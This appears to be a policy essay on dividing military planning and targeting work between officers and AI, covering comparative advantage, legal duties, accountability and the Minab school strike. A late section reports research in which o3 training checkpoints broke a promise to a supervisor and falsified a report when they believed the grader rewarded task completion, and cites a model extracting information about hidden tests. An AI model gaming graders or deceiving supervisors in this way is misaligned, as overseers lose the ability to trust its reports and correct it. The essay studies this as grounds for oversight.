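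Kulveit and colleagues argue that teams would do better if developers stopped testing AI mainly on its own. They cite earlier findings that making an AI more accurate can make its team less useful, because people find it harder to predict when a complex model will fail. This is a good reason for armed forces to test software with the people who will use it, but it doesn't show that the resulting team would beat the best machine. For example, a predictable machine that is right 85 per cent of the time might reach 92 per cent with a good reviewer, which is still worse than a less predictable machine that is right 95 per cent of the time by itself.

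### Comparative advantage

Economists use comparative advantage to argue that people can still contribute even if machines do everything better. A person can increase total output by doing the work where their disadvantage is smallest, which frees the machine for other work.

Suppose a headquarters has one machine and one officer, whose work is of equal quality but very unequal speed. All the rates are invented.

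| | Plans drafted in an hour | Or plans assessed in an hour | Assessments given up to draft one plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60 | 240 | 4 |
| Officer | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The machine is 60 times faster than the officer at drafting and 120 times faster at assessing. But the headquarters loses two assessments when the officer drafts a plan and four when the machine does, so the officer has a comparative advantage in drafting.

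If every plan needs one assessment, the machine alone can draft and assess 48 plans in an hour. The total rises to 48.8 if the officer drafts, but only to 48.4 if the officer assesses. The officer therefore adds twice as many plans by drafting as by assessing, contrary to the usual proposal that people should assess plans that software drafts.

Different rates would change the answer. An officer who could assess five plans an hour but draft only one would give up five assessments for each draft, and so should assess. Comparative advantage can therefore justify giving people some of the work, but it can't justify always giving them judgement. A headquarters would have to work out the division again whenever it bought faster software.

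The gain in this example is also tiny, since the machine can produce the extra 0.8 of a plan itself in one minute. If it spends more than a minute of each hour briefing the officer and putting the officer's draft into a usable form, the headquarters would produce more without the officer. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) write in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* that adding AI agents to a team also demands more thought and coordination from its human members. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that found that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust.

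The reply fails completely when machine capacity is plentiful, because the officer was useful only while the machine had more work than it could do. If a headquarters needed ten plans an hour, the machine alone could draft and assess them in twelve and a half minutes and be idle for the rest of the hour. If it needed 90, it could run a second copy of the software and produce up to 96. Economists developed the principle for trade between countries, which can't copy their workers.

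Machine capacity won't be plentiful everywhere. A permanent headquarters may be able to rent as many servers as it needs, while a battalion in the field may have one computer, a damaged generator and no connection to other computers. Under comparative advantage, people would then do more of the work near the front than at the rear. New kinds of work may also appear. Kulveit and colleagues describe economic models in which automation displaces people from old tasks while innovation creates new ones that favour people. One such task might be finding out which of the software's sources an enemy has corrupted, although people would keep it only until software did it better and cheaply enough.

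### What a person can still add

A person can improve on a machine whose judgements are better than theirs if they have information it lacks. A liaison officer who has talked to the mayor of the town beyond the bridge may know that the last buses leave at dawn before anyone has reported it. But if the officer can type this into the system, the machine may make better use of it than the officer would. The officer then needs only to supply information, not to judge the plan. The case for letting the officer overrule the machine is stronger when there is no time to enter the fact, or when the officer's knowledge is hard to put into words, such as a sense that the mayor was frightened of someone in the room.

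People can also help by making different mistakes from the machine's. Suppose a machine correctly judges 95 of 100 reports as true or false, an officer judges 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 23 reports on average, and the machine will be right about 19 of those. Siding with the officer on all 23 would therefore produce more mistakes than siding with the machine. But the disagreements contain four of the machine's five mistakes, so a staff with time to check some reports by other means, such as sending a drone to look, should start with those.

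Berger and colleagues write that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements has a well-documented record of beating either alone. The method works only if the officer answers before seeing the machine's answer, since otherwise the officer may adopt its mistakes. It gives people a more modest role than reviewing the machine's output, because a formula decides how much their answers count. A second program with different weaknesses could replace the person at lower cost. Cramton and Stephen were already comparing two programs in 2005.

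Knowing when to intervene is harder. Shoresh and Loewenstein studied this by pairing two chess programs, one trained to imitate strong amateur players and one that had taught itself without human games. Whenever the two disagreed on a move, a "manager" chose between them. The researchers scored each team against a third program, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Who chose the moves, with partners of similar strength | Average score |
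|---|---|
| The better partner, playing alone | 0.40 |
| Chance | Between the two partners' scores |
| A strong chess program as manager | Up to 0.50 |
| A manager trained only on which choices led to good results | 0.54 |
| A near-perfect manager that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

Almost all the potential of the team depended on choosing well between the partners. The researchers then made the self-taught partner stronger and kept the humanlike one the same. Realistic managers still produced a gain when the difference was small, but not when it was larger. The near-perfect manager still did much better than the stronger partner alone, and it used the weaker partner sparingly. The weaker partner was apparently right on a few decisions that mattered a great deal, and the realistic managers couldn't identify them.

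The trained manager was never given the rules of chess or shown the suggested moves, yet with similar partners it chose better than the strong chess program. Knowing where each partner tends to go wrong was more useful than being able to find the best move, which may help to explain how two amateurs beat grandmasters in 2005. But the manager was itself software, so people may not keep the job of deciding when a person should intervene.

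Experience still seems to matter for this job in offices. A litigator told Kahn that the most senior lawyers often get the most from AI, partly because they can quickly tell whether an argument is sound and likely to persuade a particular judge. His firm now has AI write first drafts of legal memos, which junior lawyers check. The seniors learned to recognise a good memo when junior lawyers still wrote the first drafts. An army that let software draft all its plans would need another way to train the officers who review them.

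The Ministry could test the combination premise in an exercise. The third DASH trial scored people and software separately, but not people revising the best software's plans. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical method for comparing people alone, AI alone and people assisted by AI. A fourth group of officers could write down their own answers before seeing the machine's. The judges should count the bad plans that officers fix separately from the good plans they make worse. The Ministry could use the two counts to work out how accurate the software has to become before officers should stop revising its plans.

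## Reasons to reserve decisions for people that do not depend on skill

If such an exercise showed that officers made the best software's plans worse, the allocation argument would be a reason to let the software plan alone. That result would not weaken the authority argument, which is that some decisions belong to people however well a machine would make them. Its defenders give five main reasons: the law, the need for someone to answer for a death, the claims of those who will bear the consequences, the danger of losing the machines, and the possibility that a machine is pursuing something its users don't want.

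### Legal duties

The law of armed conflict places its duties on people. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds the UK, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. Software can't owe such a duty, and no court can try it for a breach. If an attack went ahead without anyone deciding on it, nobody would have done what the law requires. On this argument, a person must decide on every attack.

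The premises support a weaker conclusion. A captain who sets limits on a ship's automatic defences and switches them on has arguably decided on the attacks that follow. She has a duty to check the targets, but she doesn't have to do it by eye. If software checks targets more reliably than her crew does, doing everything feasible to check them might even mean using it.

A person can be responsible for an attack even when nobody controls the weapon. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, in which the drones were completely beyond their operators' control and relied on AI trained to target fuel canisters. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three people who were running for shelter. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. Somebody made that choice before the launch,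 and a court could in principle try that person.

Three members of the US Congress introduced a bill the same month that leaves room for this kind of control in advance. The bill would require either meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker for intentionally lethal strikes by autonomous or AI-enabled weapons, according to *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) adds that missile defence would be exempt.

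Laws that distinguish human decisions from machine ones have to define a decision, which is harder than it sounds. The UK Ministry of Defence noted in 2018 that Nevada had once defined autonomous vehicles as those that substituted AI for human decision-making. This definition also restricted ordinary cars with crash avoidance and anti-lock brakes, so the state soon repealed the law.

Planning is mostly outside these rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House defence bill would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said this would be a "big change". Unless something like it passes, the legal argument reserves control over attacks for people but allows software to draft the plans.

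### Someone to answer for a death

The family of a child killed in a mistaken strike can reasonably want to know more than the error rate. They can ask who decided, what that person knew and why the strike went ahead, and they can demand punishment. Only a person can give that explanation, or be punished if it is inadequate. If a machine decides, the death may be nobody's fault, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. On this view, the remedy is to have a person approve any use of force that may kill.

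But adding a person to fill the gap may only put responsibility on the wrong person. An operator with little real control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure and protect those who designed and bought it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The officer who faced a reprimand after Patriot shot down the F/A-18 was close to this position.

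An operator can also lose control without noticing. In paragraph 4.19 of its 2018 note, the UK Ministry of Defence warned of the "illusion of a human made decision", in which AI has filtered out all but one rational choice. For example, software might screen forty possible targets and show an officer three, two of them plainly unsuitable. The officer would choose the third and sign for it, but the software would already have determined the choice by filtering out the other thirty-seven.

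An officer who approves a strike can genuinely answer for it only if they have some information that the software did not select, enough time and knowledge to use it, and the freedom to refuse. No officer can meet these conditions if nobody can check the software's reasoning. The people who tested the system and chose to use it can still answer for that choice, so the blame then moves up to commanders and officials. The need for someone to answer for a strike is therefore a reason to require an officer's approval only where the officer can meet these conditions.

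### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says a UN mission reported 157 deaths, though other counts differ. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times reports that it had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up some time between 2013 and 2016.

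In March the New York Times reported that a US military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the reported use of outdated targeting data as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which would breach the duty to check.

The general use of AI in the campaign is well documented. According to Just Security, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the command used Anthropic's language model Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The command used Claude through Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. The New York Times (2026) reports instead that Claude helped identify points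 of interest but did not directly create targets.

Accounts of the AI's part in this particular strike conflict, and most rest on unnamed sources.

- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, relies on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said that the compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school.
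- The Decoder summarises a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures: a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not exchange information.
- The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays three sources who told CNN that the targeting platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence. Officials ignored the warnings for "expediency".
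- Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, old images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the report under a headline that goes further than those officials did. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

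The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. Nobody has publicly established whether software put the school on the target list, moved an old entry up the list or only displayed it. It is also unclear whether a language model handled the record, how long reviewers spent on it, and whether the person who approved the strike saw any warning. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but even if he is right, how much that person knew is still unknown.

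On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning was about AI-supported targeting in general and does not establish what went wrong at Minab.

The pace of the campaign makes the warning plausible. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and giving each an hour of one person's attention would take about 42 people on duty at all times. But people may have vetted many of the targets long before, so the pace alone does not show that nobody had time to check.

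The Ministry's warning about filtering fits some of these accounts better than others. If Albergotti's sources are right, the reviewers had little reason to doubt that they were looking at a military compound. An outdated record had left them only one rational decision, and AI need not have been involved. An officer who took the blame for approving the strike on that record would be a moral crumple zone. If CNN's sources are right, officials had a real choice and software had supplied the information they needed, so they would bear a great deal of responsibility for their decision.

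### Who should set the aims

Military aims determine who runs which risks and for what purpose. Soldiers may die holding a bridge, taxpayers pay for the operation, and people who live nearby may lose their homes. In one version of the authority argument, the people who bear these consequences have a claim to set the aims. This claim, like a patient's right to refuse treatment, doesn't depend on skill. Software bears none of these consequences, so it has no such claim.

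A critic can reply that few of the people who bear the consequences of war make any of the decisions now. Those living near the bridge may be citizens of another country, and the general may be hundreds of miles from the fighting. The argument therefore supports control by an elected government much better than it supports having staff officers do the planning, because an officer drafting a plan has little more claim than the software to decide what the war is for.

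Elected leaders also can't set an aim once and leave the rest to software. Suppose they want a bridge held for three days, and the software's best plan involves flooding the farmland downstream, which nobody had thought to rule out. Someone has to tell the leaders what harm the flooding would do before the brigade acts, and the leaders must be free to change the aim. People would then weigh any trade-off that the original aim did not settle, while software could still find the plans and estimate their results.

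### Jamming, deception and loss

An enemy can jam radio links, plant false reports and destroy servers. People can still work with paper maps and whatever radios remain, so a force whose people have kept their skills is harder to stop. The Ministry gave this reason in its 2025 concept, and it holds even if people plan worse than the software.

However, jamming is often a reason to give decisions to the machine. The UK Ministry of Defence pointed out in 2018 that a drone with more capable automation depends less on remote control and copes better when radio links are contested. A distant operator cannot help a drone that has lost its link, so people provide resilience mainly where they are already present, as in a headquarters that has lost power.

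Deception is a stronger reason to involve people, but only if they have another source of information. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, says that AI models become unreliable without warning in conditions that differ from their training. A targeting program trained in one country may give wrong answers with high confidence in another. The paper adds that there is no human fail-safe in the very conditions where autonomy is most needed. An officer who sees only the program's output is unlikely to notice that someone has deceived it, whereas one who can telephone a unit at the scene might.

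People lose their skills if machines do all the work, so keeping those skills means leaving some work to people even when machines would do it better. A hypothetical example shows roughly how much practice is worthwhile. Suppose that software produces a workable plan 95 per cent of the time and practised officers do so 60 per cent of the time, that the software is unavailable one day in ten, and that officers who never practise can't produce a workable plan.

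| Arrangement | Days with a workable plan |
|---|---|
| Software always plans when available, and officers never practise | 85.5% |
| Officers plan on one in ten of the days when software is available, and whenever it is not | 88.4% |
| Officers plan every day | 60% |

With these figures, practice is worthwhile as long as it takes up less than about 19 per cent of the days when the software works. The officers could also practise in exercises, where their worse plans would do no harm. Resilience is therefore a good reason for people to do some of the planning while the machines are working, but not most of it. It is also a good reason for the Ministry to keep, as it put it in 2018, an understanding of the processes it automates.

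### A capable system with other aims

The remaining reason for human authority is that a system may be very good at doing something its users do not want. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training reinforces those that score well. A model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so developers cannot use good scores to distinguish them.

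Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run without safety training. They then trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, and the other reversed these preferences.

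Each copy then received a coding task that required it to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could complete the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of the model | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

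The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Other tests covered matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Here too, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers over the training run, while its choices between other authorities changed much less.

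This is good evidence that training can produce such a tendency, but not that military planning software has it. The main result comes from one training run of an older model on short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. However, a released model has shown related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation by the research group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

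A machine can be highly skilled and still have the wrong aim, because skill is only the ability to achieve an aim. Suppose the Ministry trains planning software on exercises in which umpires score the plans. The umpires can easily check whether the aircraft have enough fuel, but find it harder to check whether the plan puts a village at risk. Software that aims to satisfy the umpires will score well, and a more capable version will score better, partly because it is better at working out what they check. Scores of this kind are the main evidence that a machine plans better than people do, but they would not show how the software would treat a village when no umpire was looking.

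People also try to please whoever grades them. An officer who wants promotion may write the plan the general hopes to read. Armies have long dealt with this by inspecting units and dismissing officers. They also employ many officers with different ambitions, whereas every copy of a model may share the same fault.

A more serious objection is that human approval is weak protection against a system with other aims. An officer who can't tell whether a plan is good is unlikely to notice that it serves the wrong purpose. Better protections include limits on what the system can do without permission, and tests in which pleasing the grader and serving the user require different actions, as in Højmark's experiment. Someone outside the system also needs the power to shut it down. That person needs independent reports of the plans' effects on the ground, but doesn't have to plan better than the system.

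### The lives that human decisions may cost

If machines judge better than people, reserving decisions for people may kill civilians who would otherwise have lived. Suppose a force is considering 1,000 targets, of which 50 are civilian sites. Working alone, officers would fail to recognise ten of these sites and software would miss four. If the officers decide, the force hits six more civilian sites than if the software does. Being able to try someone in court afterwards does not help the families who live there. Anyone who defends human authority for its own sake has to say how many extra strikes on civilian sites they would accept to keep it.

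In some cases the force can avoid this choice by striking only when the officer and the software both agree. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss the same civilian site less than once on average among the 50. But their mistakes would be related if both relied on the same outdated record. The force would also pass up more genuine military targets. That is often acceptable in a strike planned for weeks, but not for a battery with a missile coming towards it, which is a good reason to exempt missile defence.

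Evidence that AI makes targeting safer is thin. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars into early American use of AI in Somalia, found no evidence that AI reduced harm. Civilian harm rose when the US introduced it, but that doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, and the systems were much older than today's. Albergotti, however, argues that AI might have prevented the Minab strike, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

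A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, because faster targeting allows more strikes. If a force makes 1,000 strikes and 2 per cent hit the wrong place, it makes 20 mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but the force makes 5,000 strikes, it makes 50 mistakes. Better software can't determine how many strikes a campaign needs, because that depends partly on the campaign's aims.

### What each reason gives people

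The five reasons give people different kinds of work, and none of them by itself gives people all judgement, context-reading and planning.

| Reason | What it supports | What it leaves open to machines |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties fall on people | Approving force, or setting limits on its use in advance | Checking targets and drafting plans |
| Someone must answer for a death | Approving force, with a real chance to refuse | Everything before approval, if the person can still check it |
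| Those who bear the consequences should set the aims | Setting aims and settling new trade-offs | Finding ways to achieve the aims |
| Systems may fail or be deceived | Keeping fallback skills and separate sources of information | Most of the work while the systems function |
| A system's aims may differ from its users' | Testing, limiting and stopping the system | Planning within those limits |

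Approving force requires some of the understanding that the table leaves to machines. A brigade commander might let software analyse the mission and draft every plan for holding a bridge. To be able to refuse a plan, though, she has to know that the bridge matters only because civilians need to cross it. She also needs someone, such as a liaison officer in the town, whose reports don't pass through the software, to tell her whether the civilians are still coming. The liaison officer doesn't have to understand the situation better than the software, only well enough for the commander to know when to ask questions.
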